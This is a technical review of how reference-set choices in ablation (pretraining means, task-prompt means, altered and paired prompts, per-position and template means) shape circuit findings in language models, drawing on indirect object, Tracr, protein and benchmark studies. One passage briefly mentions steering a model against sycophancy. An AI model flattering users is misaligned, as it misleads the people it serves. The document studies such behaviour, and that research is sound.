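The mix of text in a pretraining corpus affects the mean activation. Gao and colleagues combined 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive Python with 25 billion tokens closer to the full range of Python code, and trained some of their smaller models on the simple part alone. Because all of this text is Python, replacing an activation with its mean preserves any signal that the text is Python code. In a model trained on the whole web, where code is a minority, replacing the activation with the pretraining mean would remove most of that signal.

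The mixture can also change during training. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained their largest models on web pages, scientific text, code and mathematics, then put more weight on mathematics, code and synthetic reasoning for the last 15 percent of the steps. A researcher could average over the first mixture, the second, or both in proportion to their use, and call any of these the pretraining mean. For many models, the developer has not released the original data, so researchers have to use a substitute such as OpenWebText.

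A head's pretraining mean can also depend on how far into documents the researcher samples. One head in Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, so the same two brackets produce a weaker output in a long passage than in a short one. This causes the model to make mistakes on long nested lists. Task prompts are often a line or two long, while most positions in a long document have hundreds of tokens before them.

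Rare contexts have little effect on the mean itself. A sample that contains no sentences like the task prompts gives almost the same mean as one that contains a few. The mean depends far more on the common contexts, because they make up nearly all of the sample.

A component may have most of its effect in contexts that barely affect its mean. About half of the benefit that McDougall and colleagues measured for their head came from 5 percent of the completions. The mean over general text mostly reflects the other 95 percent, so replacing the head's output with that mean in one of the important contexts nearly switches the head off.

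The mean may also match no context. Some nodes in the bracket-counting task take three values, for code outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Suppose the values are 0, 1 and 2, and the three cases make up 90, 8 and 2 percent of the corpus. The mean is then 0.12, which no piece of code produces. If a later part of the model only checks whether the value exceeds 1.5, it will respond to the mean as it would to code outside a nested list.

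Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information about the prompt, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing, so that the model processes the prompt as a different one or as something unlike any text it was trained on. On a prompt with a nested list, the value 0.12 does both, and the measured drop doesn't show how much comes from each. The problem is worse for components with several functions. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) starts from earlier findings that one component can have different functions on different kinds of input. A pretraining mean blends the component's outputs on all these kinds of input in proportion to how common they are. Gao and colleagues accept that averages can push a model into unnatural states, but expect this to hurt a circuit's score more often than it helps.

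### Two reference sets in one study

Kapl and colleagues measured the damage from mean ablation in two ways, using a broad average for one measurement and a narrower average for the other. They compared three language models to find out which attention heads each one relies on to learn from its context. One was an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters, one grew during training by duplicating its layers, and one runs some of its layers twice. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Function-vector heads carry a representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. They ablated between 1 and 20 percent of the heads, starting with the highest-ranked of each kind.

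| | Few-shot test | Token-loss test |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | Prompts from 19 tasks, each with ten solved examples | 10,000 educational web documents |
| Reference set | Last tokens of prompts from 29 other tasks | Natural text |
| Positions replaced | The last position of the prompt, and of each later step as the model writes its answer | All positions |
| Score | Word overlap with the right answer | Fall in loss from around the 50th token to around the 500th |

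In all three models, ablating function-vector heads hurt the few-shot score more than ablating induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the token-loss score. Ablating larger shares of the induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one on both tests.

Results are easy to compare within one test, because every head and every model gets its mean from the same kind of input, but harder to compare between tests, because the reference set and the positions change along with the behaviour. An average over the last tokens of 29 tasks keeps what those tokens have in common, such as a signal that an answer is due, and removes the information about which task it is, which function-vector heads are supposed to carry. A natural-text mean would also remove most of the answer signal, so it might have made the few-shot drops larger, though not necessarily by the same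 amount for both kinds of head.

In an earlier study, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using the ablation method that Kapl and colleagues later followed. They replaced each head's output with its average over a single reference set, their task dataset, and measured both few-shot accuracy and token loss on the Pile, a large collection of varied text. Function-vector heads again mattered more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy. Induction heads mattered more for token loss in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as the models grew. The pattern appears with one reference set and with two, so the change of set probably does not cause it.

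Using a single reference set does not make the sizes of the drops comparable. A mean over task prompts is fairly close to a head's usual output on such prompts, but it may be far from its usual output on the Pile, where the distance between the task mean and the Pile mean adds to the change in the head's output. So Yin and Steinhardt kept the replacement value fixed while the size of the intervention varied, whereas Kapl and colleagues used a replacement value suited to each kind of input.

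The token-loss score subtracts the loss late in a document from the loss early on, so damage that is equal at both points cancels out. Kapl and colleagues found that the damage from ablating function-vector heads levelled off after the first tokens, while the damage from ablating induction heads kept growing. Ablating a head could therefore do damage throughout a document and barely affect this score. To find out how much the choice of reference set contributes, a researcher would have to run both tests with both means and compare the losses at each position as well as the summary scores.

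## Averaging over task prompts or altered prompts

Replacing an activation with its mean over pretraining text removes both the general signal to produce a name and the information about which name is right. A researcher who wants to explain only the choice between the two names needs a reference set in which a name always comes next. The task prompts meet this requirement, but Wang and colleagues chose instead to average over altered prompts with the same sentence structure and three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to".

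### What the two sets hold constant

Their reason is how GPT-2 small solves the task. In the sentence about Mary and John, a few heads, which Wang and colleagues call duplicate token heads and induction heads, respond at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before and where. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the last token, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John" and towards "Mary".

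Every task prompt repeats a name, so a duplicate token head's mean output over task prompts still marks the third name as a repeat. If the researcher replaces the head's output with this mean, the S-inhibition heads can still attend to that token and pass on its name. Part of the mechanism then keeps working even though she has supposedly removed the head that starts it. In the three-name prompts no name occurs twice, so the head's mean output over them doesn't mark the third name as a repeat.

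Wang and colleagues also showed that the model relies on repetition. Between the trip to the store and John's gift, they inserted a sentence that repeats the right name as well, such as one about Mary having a good day. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name first in 23 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, this error rate was only 0.4 percent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

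| Information in the activation | Mean over task prompts | Mean over three-name prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A name should come next | Kept | Kept |
| One name occurs twice | Kept | Removed |
| Where that name first occurred | Kept if it is the same in every prompt, mostly removed if it varies evenly | Removed |
| Which names the prompt contains | Mostly removed | Mostly removed |

The position of the first "John" matters because the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues found that the position signal has the larger effect. If the repeated name always came second in the opening clause, as in "Mary and John", its position would reveal the answer on every prompt, and a mean over those prompts would preserve that information. Wang and colleagues averaged within one sentence template at a time, which would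 create this problem if the template fixed the order of the names.

The mean over task prompts and the mean over altered prompts both keep the signal that a name should come next, so the 26-head circuit explains only how GPT-2 small picks the right name when it is already going to produce a name.

### How much difference the two means make

Li and Janson tried both kinds of mean on this task. They ablated each of the 156 heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small separately and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions after ablation. This divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. Unlike the logit difference, it counts changes in the probability of every token.

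They compared both results with paired replacement (called counterfactual ablation in the earlier table of methods), which takes each replacement activation from an altered version of the same prompt.

| | Task-prompt mean | Altered-prompt mean | Paired replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with paired replacement | 0.825 | 0.833 | 1 |
| Average damage per component | 0.0405 | 0.0412 | 0.0296 |
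| Least damage any constant could do, as a share of the measured damage (median component) | 33.0% | 31.7% | 88.9% |

A rank correlation of 1 means two methods put the components in the same order of importance, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The two means look almost interchangeable here, because their average damage differs by less than 2 percent and their rankings agree with those from paired replacement about equally well.

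However, two rankings can both resemble a third without resembling each other as closely. If their correlations with the third are *a* and *b*, their correlation with each other is at least

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

For 0.825 and 0.833 this comes to 0.37. The two figures in the table therefore guarantee only a loose similarity between the rankings, although their actual correlation may be much higher.

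Even a correlation near 1 could hide a large change in one head. If two rankings of 156 components were identical except that one head was 100 places lower in the second, their rank correlation would still be 0.984. Averages and medians can hide changes too, since a few heads can gain importance while others lose it.

The heads most likely to differ are the ones that detect the repeated name or pass that information on. Wang and colleagues identified eight with a clear effect: two duplicate token heads, two induction heads and the four S-inhibition heads. These are about 5 percent of the components compared. The full results in Li and Janson's appendix include correlations and summary figures but no scores for individual heads, so they don't show whether these eight differed.

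The agreement may also have a simpler explanation. Li and Janson say the altered prompts replace the original names with "random distinct names", which could mean three different names. But in their appendix's example, Alice and Bob become Charlie and David, and Charlie occurs twice, as Alice did. That altered prompt is another task prompt. If all the altered prompts followed this pattern, both means came from the same kind of sentence and had to be nearly equal. If the prompts had three different names, the comparison is evidence that the choice matters little for the typical component.

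The way they averaged also makes the two means more likely to give similar results. Both means mixed all the sentence templates at each token position, so both removed much of the same grammatical information. The measure they used includes the resulting damage whether or not it affects the choice of name.

### Five ways to alter the same prompt

"Altered prompts" can thus refer to quite different reference sets. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and concepts inside language models, supplies eight altered versions of every indirect object prompt. Four of them appear below with the version from Wang and colleagues, all applied to "Mary and John … John gave", where the right answer is Mary.

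| Alteration | Result | First two names | A name occurs twice | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three new names | Gary and Nora … Naomi gave | Changed | No | None |
| New third name only | Mary and John … Naomi gave | Same | No | None |
| Two new names in the same pattern | Gary and Nora … Nora gave | Changed | Yes, same place | Gary |
| Other name repeated | Mary and John … Mary gave | Same | Yes, other place | John |
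| First two names swapped | John and Mary … John gave | Same, in reverse order | Yes, other place | Mary |

Mueller and colleagues use the second version to score circuits and call it "ABC", which is also Wang and colleagues' label for the first. A circuit must include the components that supply the two candidate names when all three names change, but it can omit them when only the third name changes, because the replacement activations still contain both candidates.

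Wang and colleagues measured the effect of two such alterations on the same heads. They first replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the repeated name first occurred in a different place. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88 percent of the drop caused by replacing the outputs of the S-inhibition heads. When they instead used sentences in which a different name was repeated in the same places, the reduction was less than 8 percent of the S-inhibition drop. The heads are necessary when the altered prompts change the position but not when they change only the name, because they mainly contribute information about position.

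A researcher who had run only the second experiment might have concluded that the heads play no part in the task. Together, the two experiments show which information the heads supply. Mueller and colleagues use altered prompts for the same purpose in another part of their benchmark. They swap the first two names or change which one is repeated, which helps to separate the position of the repeated name from the name itself.

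According to Mueller and colleagues, the altered input largely defines the task. For example, if the alteration replaces an original name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, rather than just producing the right name. Miller and colleagues go further, arguing that a set of prompts has no single correct circuit because the type of ablation determines what the circuit has to do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) includes this dependence in its definition of a circuit as a small part of the model that preserves much of the model's performance "under a specified intervention and evaluation procedure".

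Researchers often reuse a prompt alteration from earlier work. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) studies six variants of the indirect object task, including one with passive sentences, and uses what it calls the canonical ABC prompt of Wang and colleagues for all six.

### A new reference set for every prompt

Averaging over altered prompts gives a replacement that is the same for many task prompts. Paired replacement gives each prompt *x* its own reference set with a single member, its altered version *x*′. The ablation then removes

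*a*(*x*) − *a*(*x*′),

which is only the part of the activation that differs between the two prompts. Wang and colleagues used their three-name prompts in both ways. For ablating heads they took the average, and for tracing which heads affect the output directly they took the activation from the matching altered prompt.

Whatever *x* and *x*′ have in common stays in the activation, even if it varies widely across task prompts. If the task prompts mention many different shops and gifts, a mean over them blends them all, but an altered version of the sentence about the drink still mentions the store and the drink. Paired replacement is therefore only a partial ablation in Li and Janson's sense, and the information it keeps can help with the task. The paired prompts in the `set_or_string` task hid the variable's name in the same way.

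Such a leak is harmless if the information is irrelevant to the question. The gift doesn't determine who receives it, and keeping it in place prevents the researcher from mistaking a component that handles gifts for one that handles names. The leak becomes a problem when the model needs the shared information for the behaviour under study. In the version with a new third name, for instance, the shared information includes the two names the model has to choose between.

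In Li and Janson's comparison, paired replacement did 28 percent less damage on average than the altered-prompt mean. Leaked information could explain this. But the mean may also do more damage because it gives later components a blend of many sentences that conflicts with the rest of the prompt. Paired activations conflict less because the two prompts share most of their words. The average damage doesn't separate these two effects.

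Mueller and colleagues cite the common argument that taking replacements from altered inputs gives each component a value it would have on some input. A mean need not be such a value. However, this argument considers each component separately. An ablated run combines some activations from *x* with others from *x*′, and that combination may not occur on any single prompt.

The altered prompt's right answer also matters. Li and Janson imagine a classifier with two possible inputs, each with its own label, that depends on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, the classifier could do no better than give each label a probability of one half. If the researcher inserts the component's activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1. On their measure, the damage is log 2, or about 0.69, in the first case and infinite in the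 second.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale with the component from the earlier example, which writes *u* for whether a name occurs twice and *v* for which one. Pairing each prompt with one that repeats the other name changes the component's output from (1, *s*) to (1, −*s*), so the margin falls by 2, from 3 to 1. With the task-prompt mean, (1, 0), it fell by 1. Both replacements leave *u* unchanged, but the mean removes the information about which name is repeated, while the value from the paired prompt reverses it.

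Some behaviours have no suitable prompt pairs, because researchers usually copy activations between matching token positions and the two prompts have to line up word for word. In Li and Janson's example, "Paris is a city in the country of" and its negation, the word "not" pushes every later word back by one place, so most positions receive an activation that belongs to the preceding word. Tasks that depend on sentence order or misspelled words cause similar problems.

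Unmatched text is not always a workable substitute. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a method that finds a circuit by comparing how active its features are on target prompts and on a contrast set, then uses the circuit to steer the model. The contrast set is used for comparison, not ablation, but choosing it is similar to choosing a reference class for ablation. An experiment on Gemma 2 2B changed the contrast set and kept the target prompts the same. For toxic text, replacing the original contrast set with OpenWebText left an overlap of only 0.07 between the old and new circuits (shared connections divided by all connections in either). Yet the steering vectors stayed fairly similar (a cosine of at least 0.60, where 1 means the same direction), and steering still worked.

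The study tested sycophancy with multiple-choice questions, and the method failed entirely when it used general text for comparison. That text contained no multiple-choice questions, so the comparison could not separate features of sycophancy from features of the question format. A matched contrast set holds the format constant, much as the three-name prompts hold the sentence structure constant.

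### Four alterations of a protein sequence

In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) ran circuit discovery on the same task with several kinds of altered input. They studied ESM-3, a model trained on proteins, whose tokens are mostly amino acids. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, either exactly or with some substitutions. They hid one amino acid in one copy for the model to fill in, which it can do using the other copy. ESM-3 was right 99 percent of the time on natural proteins with exact repeats and 79 percent on those with approximate repeats. The circuit experiments used only sequences that the model handled well.

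To remove the information about the repeat, they altered only the other copy in the sequence. They compared circuits from four alterations.

| Alteration of the other copy | What remains of it |
|---|---|
| Replace every amino acid with its likeliest substitute in evolution | Biochemical similarity at each position |
| Replace half of the amino acids with their least likely substitutes | The other half |
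| Shuffle the amino acids | The same amino acids in a different order |
| Mask every amino acid | Its length and location |

Before looking for circuits, they checked that the alterations worked. All four greatly reduced the model's accuracy, while the same changes to a control segment at the same distance on the other side reduced it much less. Altering only 20 percent of the copy had a weaker effect, so they did not use it to find circuits.

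They ranked heads and MLPs by a gradient-based estimate of importance and looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of 85 percent. They replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from the altered sequence. With the most likely substitutes, the circuits contained about 14 percent of the components for exact repeats, both natural and artificial, and about 17 percent for approximate repeats. The other alterations mostly required larger circuits, although replacing half of the amino acids with unlikely substitutes gave circuits of similar size for exact repeats.

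The small circuits might have been a product of leakage. A likely substitute resembles the original amino acid, so activations from the altered copy could still indicate that a similar segment exists, and the circuit would not need the components that detect the similarity. Pomerants and colleagues evaluated the circuit found with each alteration under the other alterations, which leave different information in place. The small circuits remained highly faithful, even under alterations that had produced larger circuits. If they had depended on leaked similarity, they should have done much worse when the replacement activations came from a masked or shuffled copy.

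Most of the components in the circuits found with likely substitutes also appeared in the circuits found with the other alterations, especially for approximate repeats. Of the individual neurons found with likely substitutes, 83 percent also appeared with shuffled copies. The share was lower, at 73.5 percent, among neurons that respond to biochemical groupings of amino acids. One would most expect a difference in this group, because substitution preserves biochemical similarity at each position and shuffling does not.

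Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of alteration affects the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it contains. They think some alterations rank the important components better, so fewer unimportant ones are included before the circuit reaches the threshold. Their results support this for the four alterations they compared.

The 85 percent threshold does not mean quite the same thing under each alteration, however. They define faithfulness as

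(*L*_circuit − *L*_altered) / (*L*_full − *L*_altered),

where *L* is the average log probability of the right amino acid, *L*_full is its value for the intact model and *L*_altered its value when every component has its activation from the altered sequence. The zero point therefore depends on the reference set. Suppose *L*_full is −0.1 and *L*_altered is −3 under one alteration and −2 under another (invented figures). A faithfulness of 85 percent then requires a log probability of −0.535 in the first case and −0.385 in the second, or typical probabilities of about 59 and 68 percent. The alteration that does less damage sets a stricter test. The effect may be small in this study, because the four alterations reduced the model's performance by similar amounts.

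All four alterations also remove the match between the two copies and differ only in what they replace it with. None resembles the indirect object alteration that keeps a repeat in the same place and changes only the names. The study therefore shows that circuits can be stable across different ways of removing one piece of information, but it does not test the effect of changing which information is removed. In the indirect object task, that change took the effect of the duplicate token and induction heads from at least 88 percent to below 8 percent.

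### One set of pairs for everyone

A task prompt can be altered in many ways, so Mueller and colleagues' benchmark fixes the altered versions of each prompt and scores every submitted circuit on the same ones. Otherwise, a method could score better just because its inventors had chosen an easier alteration. The circuit tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

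They report two scores, both based on faithfulness at circuit sizes ranging from 0.1 percent of the model's connections to all of them. One is the average distance between the circuit's faithfulness and 1, the full model's faithfulness, so lower is better. The other is the average faithfulness itself, which is higher for circuits that do the task better. For both scores, everything outside the circuit receives its activation from the paired prompt.

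Edge attribution patching, one of the methods in the comparison, uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each connection. Mueller and colleagues ran it once with mean activations as the replacements and once with activations from the paired prompts. These are the scores for the indirect object task.

| Model | Distance from full model, means | Distance from full model, pairs | Average faithfulness, means | Average faithfulness, pairs |
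|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

Circuits found with pairs came closer to the full model in all four cases. Mueller and colleagues say this was to be expected, because searching with pairs resembled the test more closely. On the other score, average faithfulness, the circuits found with means scored higher for Qwen and Llama.

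They also tested the methods on a small model that they had trained to solve the indirect object task with a known circuit. Because they knew the circuit, they could check whether a method scored the connections in it higher than the rest, without ablating anything for the evaluation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, edge attribution patching scored 0.78 with means and 0.73 with pairs. This small difference on one artificial model is only weak evidence that means are better. But the large advantage that pairs had on GPT-2 small does not appear here, where the evaluation does not use the paired prompts.

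The results held on new prompts. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported scores from a competition based on the benchmark. The competition's private test set used names and objects that do not occur in the public one. For GPT-2 small, the distance from the full model was 0.29 with means and 0.03 with pairs. For Qwen, average faithfulness was again higher with means, at 0.71 against 0.26. The scores therefore do not depend on particular names, but they could still depend on the type of alteration, because the competition kept the benchmark's fixed pairs.

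Fixed pairs make two methods comparable even if the pairs poorly suit a researcher's question. A method that ranks first has found the circuits that score best under one alteration, which here replaces the third name and keeps the other two. Mueller and colleagues have published all eight altered versions of each indirect object prompt, so a researcher could score the same circuits with the other seven and see whether the ranking of methods changes.

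## Matching token position and sentence template

When two prompts line up word for word, each token has one counterpart, so it is clear which activation should replace which. To compute an average, the researcher must also decide which tokens to average together, because every prompt in the reference set supplies an activation at each of its tokens. Two researchers who decide this differently can insert different values even if they start from the same prompts.

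### Three averages from the same prompts

Let *a*(*x*, *t*) be the component's activation on prompt *x* at token position *t*. The researcher can compute three kinds of mean:

- A pooled mean, μ, averages over all prompts and all positions. She inserts the same value everywhere.
- A per-position mean, μ_t, averages over all prompts at position *t*. She inserts it only at that position.
- A template mean, μ_t,k, averages at position *t* over the prompts with sentence template *k*. She inserts it only at that position of prompts with that template.

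Two templates from the indirect object task can have different tokens at the same position. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the tenth of 14 tokens is the second "John". In "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", the tenth of 15 tokens is the full stop. Suppose a component outputs 1 at every name and 0 at every other token, and half the reference prompts follow each template. A researcher ablates the component at the second "John" of the first template, where its output is 1.

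| Mean | Replacement | Change | What the mean preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 6/29 ≈ 0.21 | 0.79 | What all tokens have in common |
| Per-position | 0.5 | 0.5 | The position, and the grammatical role where the templates agree on it |
| Template | 1 | 0 | The position and the grammatical role |

The general relation between the three is

*a*(*x*, *t*) − μ = (*a*(*x*, *t*) − μ_t,k) + (μ_t,k − μ_t) + (μ_t − μ).

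Ablation with the template mean removes only *a*(*x*, *t*) − μ_t,k, the difference between this prompt and others with the same template. Ablation with the per-position mean also removes the difference between templates, μ_t,k − μ_t. Ablation with the pooled mean removes both differences and the difference between positions, μ_t − μ.

Wang and colleagues ablated heads at individual token positions and wanted to preserve grammatical information unrelated to choosing between the names. Since one position can hold a subject in one template and a conjunction in another, they averaged only over prompts with the same template. If they had averaged each position across templates, later heads would have received a blend of "this is a name" and "this is a full stop", and any resulting damage would have counted as evidence that the ablated head matters for the task. However, each template mean comes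 from fewer prompts and is therefore noisier. The same trade-off arises in probability theory with the rule of choosing the narrowest reference class.

### A connection that carries only position

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. Miller and colleagues studied the role of position in a model compiled this way, X-Proportion, so they knew completely how it worked. The model reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are x. For the string y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4.

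An MLP in the first layer marks each x, and an attention head in the second layer averages these marks over the characters up to the current one. The head also has a direct connection from the model's input, but it uses only the code for each character's position from this connection, which lets it separate earlier characters from later ones.

Zero ablation removes the position codes and the model fails, so the circuit has to include the connection. Resample ablation replaces the code for the third position with the code for the same position in another string. The two codes are identical, so the output doesn't change, and the circuit can omit the connection.

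Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this model to test three automatic methods for finding circuits. They treated the circuit needed under zero ablation as correct, although all three methods used or approximated resample ablation, and the methods did not fully recover it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score connections instead of whole components, then compared the results with the circuit needed under resample ablation. This time, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly, both for X-Proportion and for a compiled model that reverses its input. The earlier failures came from comparing the methods' results with a circuit defined by a different type of ablation. Miller and colleagues conclude that a researcher has to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task.

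They compared only zero and resample ablation on this connection, so we can only infer the effect of mean ablation. A per-position mean should do no damage, because the code at each position is the same in every string and therefore equals its mean.

A pooled mean should break the model. Suppose the head's attention score is 1 when a character is at or before the current position and 0 when it comes later. With five characters, 15 of the 25 possible pairs score 1. If the pooled mean replaces every position code, every pair gets the average score, 15/25 = 0.6. The head then attends equally to all five characters, including later ones, and outputs 0.4 at every position, which is correct only at the last. (*Tracr* handles the beginning-of-string token by a separate rule, which could change the exact value.) Zero ablation also makes the scores equal, at 0. For this connection, a pooled mean would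 therefore act like zero ablation, while a per-position mean from the same strings would act like resampling.

Resampling also requires matching the token position. An activation drawn from a random position in another string would give the head the wrong position code, and the connection would again look necessary.

### The first token

Differences between positions are especially large at the start of a text. In many language models, a few entries of the residual stream reach enormous values at certain tokens, often the first. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that these values vary much less, relative to their size, than other activations. Setting them to zero where they first appeared raised LLaMA2-7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to infinity on all three test datasets. In the larger LLaMA2-13B, perplexity rose to between about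 4,800 and 5,700.

Later work explains why so little of this activation depends on the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the jump in the activation's size to one layer, after which the first token's activation points in almost the same direction for every input. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes such near-constant activations as implicit parameters of the model. Replacing them with a per-position mean would change them very little, while zero ablation removes something the rest of the network relies on.

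A mean pooled across token positions can be atypical at every position. Suppose one entry of a component's output is 1,000 at the first token and 1 at each of the other 99 tokens in a text. The pooled mean is about 11, which is roughly 1 percent of the usual value at the first token and 11 times the usual value everywhere else. A researcher who ablated the component with this mean might conclude that the model depends on the component's output at ordinary tokens, when the damage came from inserting a value that is typical of neither the first token nor the others.

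*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) avoids the problem by using one mean for the first token and another for all later tokens. The study computed both means on one collection of text and inserted them while the models ran on three others. Two groups are enough to handle the difference in scale, and texts don't have to line up beyond the first token. But this method would not preserve the position codes in X-Proportion, because the second mean averages over all later positions.

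### Ablating everywhere or only at named positions

Researchers also choose which token positions to ablate. Wang and colleagues' circuit, for example, includes the duplicate token heads only at the second "John". In their faithfulness test, they kept these heads' outputs at that token and replaced them with a mean at every other token. A researcher can instead include or exclude each head for the whole prompt, ablating the excluded heads at every position and leaving the included heads alone.

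Miller and colleagues surveyed seven earlier studies, of which three distinguished between token positions and three did not. The seventh, on completing documentation for Python functions, used specific positions to find its circuit but ignored them when testing it.

Miller and colleagues found that ablating at all positions on the indirect object circuit gave consistently lower faithfulness than following the positions named in the circuit. This is surprising because the all-position test leaves the circuit's heads intact at more tokens. A likely explanation is that these heads also produce signals at the unnamed tokens that work against the right answer, and the position-specific test removes those signals.

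Ablating individual connections while following the named positions gave the highest scores, with a median well above 100 percent. Miller and colleagues found this concerning because that version of the test best represents Wang and colleagues' claims about the model. For the documentation circuit, distinguishing positions gave low scores, which Miller and colleagues took as a sign that its heads contribute significantly at positions the circuit doesn't name. So restricting a circuit to named positions can raise or lower its score, depending on what its heads do elsewhere.

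### Text of varying length

Per-position means make sense only if a position has a similar role in every text. Park and colleagues ran a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. They used a separate mean for each head and position, but mean ablation still hardly distinguished two groups of heads.

They attribute this to differences in the phase of reasoning as well as in length and content. The model could write up to about 32,000 tokens per problem. At token 500, it might be setting up an equation in one solution, checking its arithmetic in a second and repeating itself in a third. Averaging activations at token 500 across solutions therefore mixes tokens with different roles. At late positions, the mean comes only from the few problems with the longest solutions. Counting positions back from the end would align the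 final answers but misalign the openings.

Zero ablation distinguished the groups more clearly. On the same competition, ablating the heads that had appeared with reasoning training reduced the model's score from 66.2 to 59.0, while ablating the heads associated with the earlier model reduced it to 53.0. The order was reversed on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where the intact model scored 26.6. Its score fell to 16.6 without the reasoning-training heads and to 23.3 without the earlier model's heads. These results don't establish that using the mean obscured a difference between the groups in the pilot. The two groups might matter about equally when the heads keep their average output, and differ only when that output is removed. Separating these explanations would require a reference set that matched the phase of reasoning.

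A related problem arises when the model generates text, even if its answers are short. In their few-shot test, Kapl and colleagues kept inserting the mean from the last prompt token while the model wrote its answer. At later tokens, the model may be halfway through a word or finishing its answer, so the inserted mean is typical of a different position.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) match texts by labelling stretches of text by role, without counting tokens. For example, "war" is the subject in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", and the two words "Black Plague" can have the same label in another prompt. They call the set of labels a schema. To score a connection, they add up its estimated effects within each labelled stretch and average the totals over prompts.

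Their reason for keeping positions separate is about scoring connections, not calculating means, but pooling causes similar problems in both. When effects are summed across positions, a connection that helps at one token and hurts at another can score close to zero, and a connection with small effects at many tokens can outscore one with a large effect at a single token. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, allowing effects at different positions to cancel changed 17.1 percent of the top 1 percent of connections. Repeating the same scoring method on different samples of prompts changed only 3.9 percent.

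Circuits found with schemas reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored position. On a task about start and end years, a language model that wrote the schema from the prompts alone gave all four digits of the start year one label. When Haklay and colleagues also told it which tokens most influenced the model under study, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-designed schema did. Smaller circuits found with the single label were less faithful than those found with separate labels.

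The same labels could define reference sets. A researcher could average a head's output at the third name across all templates, wherever that name falls. The average would preserve the name's role but not its exact position. However, Haklay and colleagues require every text to contain the same labelled stretches in the same order. Sentences about wars and gifts meet this requirement, but long solutions do not, because they may or may not include a check, a mistake and a second attempt.

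### From one template to others

Matching the template keeps the grammar constant, but the result then describes the model only on that kind of sentence. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the 26-head indirect object circuit on new formats. One format repeats the correct name once more by adding, after the trip to the store, that Mary was happy. Another repeats it twice more. They report faithfulness as a ratio, so 1 is a perfect match.

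| Times "Mary" occurs | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit kept giving the right answer while the full model became less certain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The circuit includes the duplicate token heads only at the second "John". At the second "Mary", the ablation replaces those heads' output with its mean, which removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated. The S-inhibition heads then receive only the signal that "John" is repeated, and they steer the model away from that name. One of these heads attends about equally to both repeated names in the intact model, but more than twice as strongly to "John" in the ablated model.

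On the original prompts, only John's name is repeated, so removing the signal at other positions does no harm. The faithfulness of 0.895 on these prompts did not show that the test itself would indicate the right answer on a slightly different sentence.

The list of heads transferred much better than the score. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits, they found the same 26 heads for both formats. The original circuit had 110 connections, and they only had to add 10 for the format with one extra "Mary" and 20 for the format with two. Faithfulness was then 0.77 and 0.79, respectively. So the original experiments had identified heads with a more general function, but the circuit's token positions were specific to the original format.

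The same head can also perform the same function using different information. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by finding the signals that make each head attend where it does. Their method subtracts signals from the residual stream, so it needs no reference set. They used 15 templates with different wording and varied the order of the first two names.

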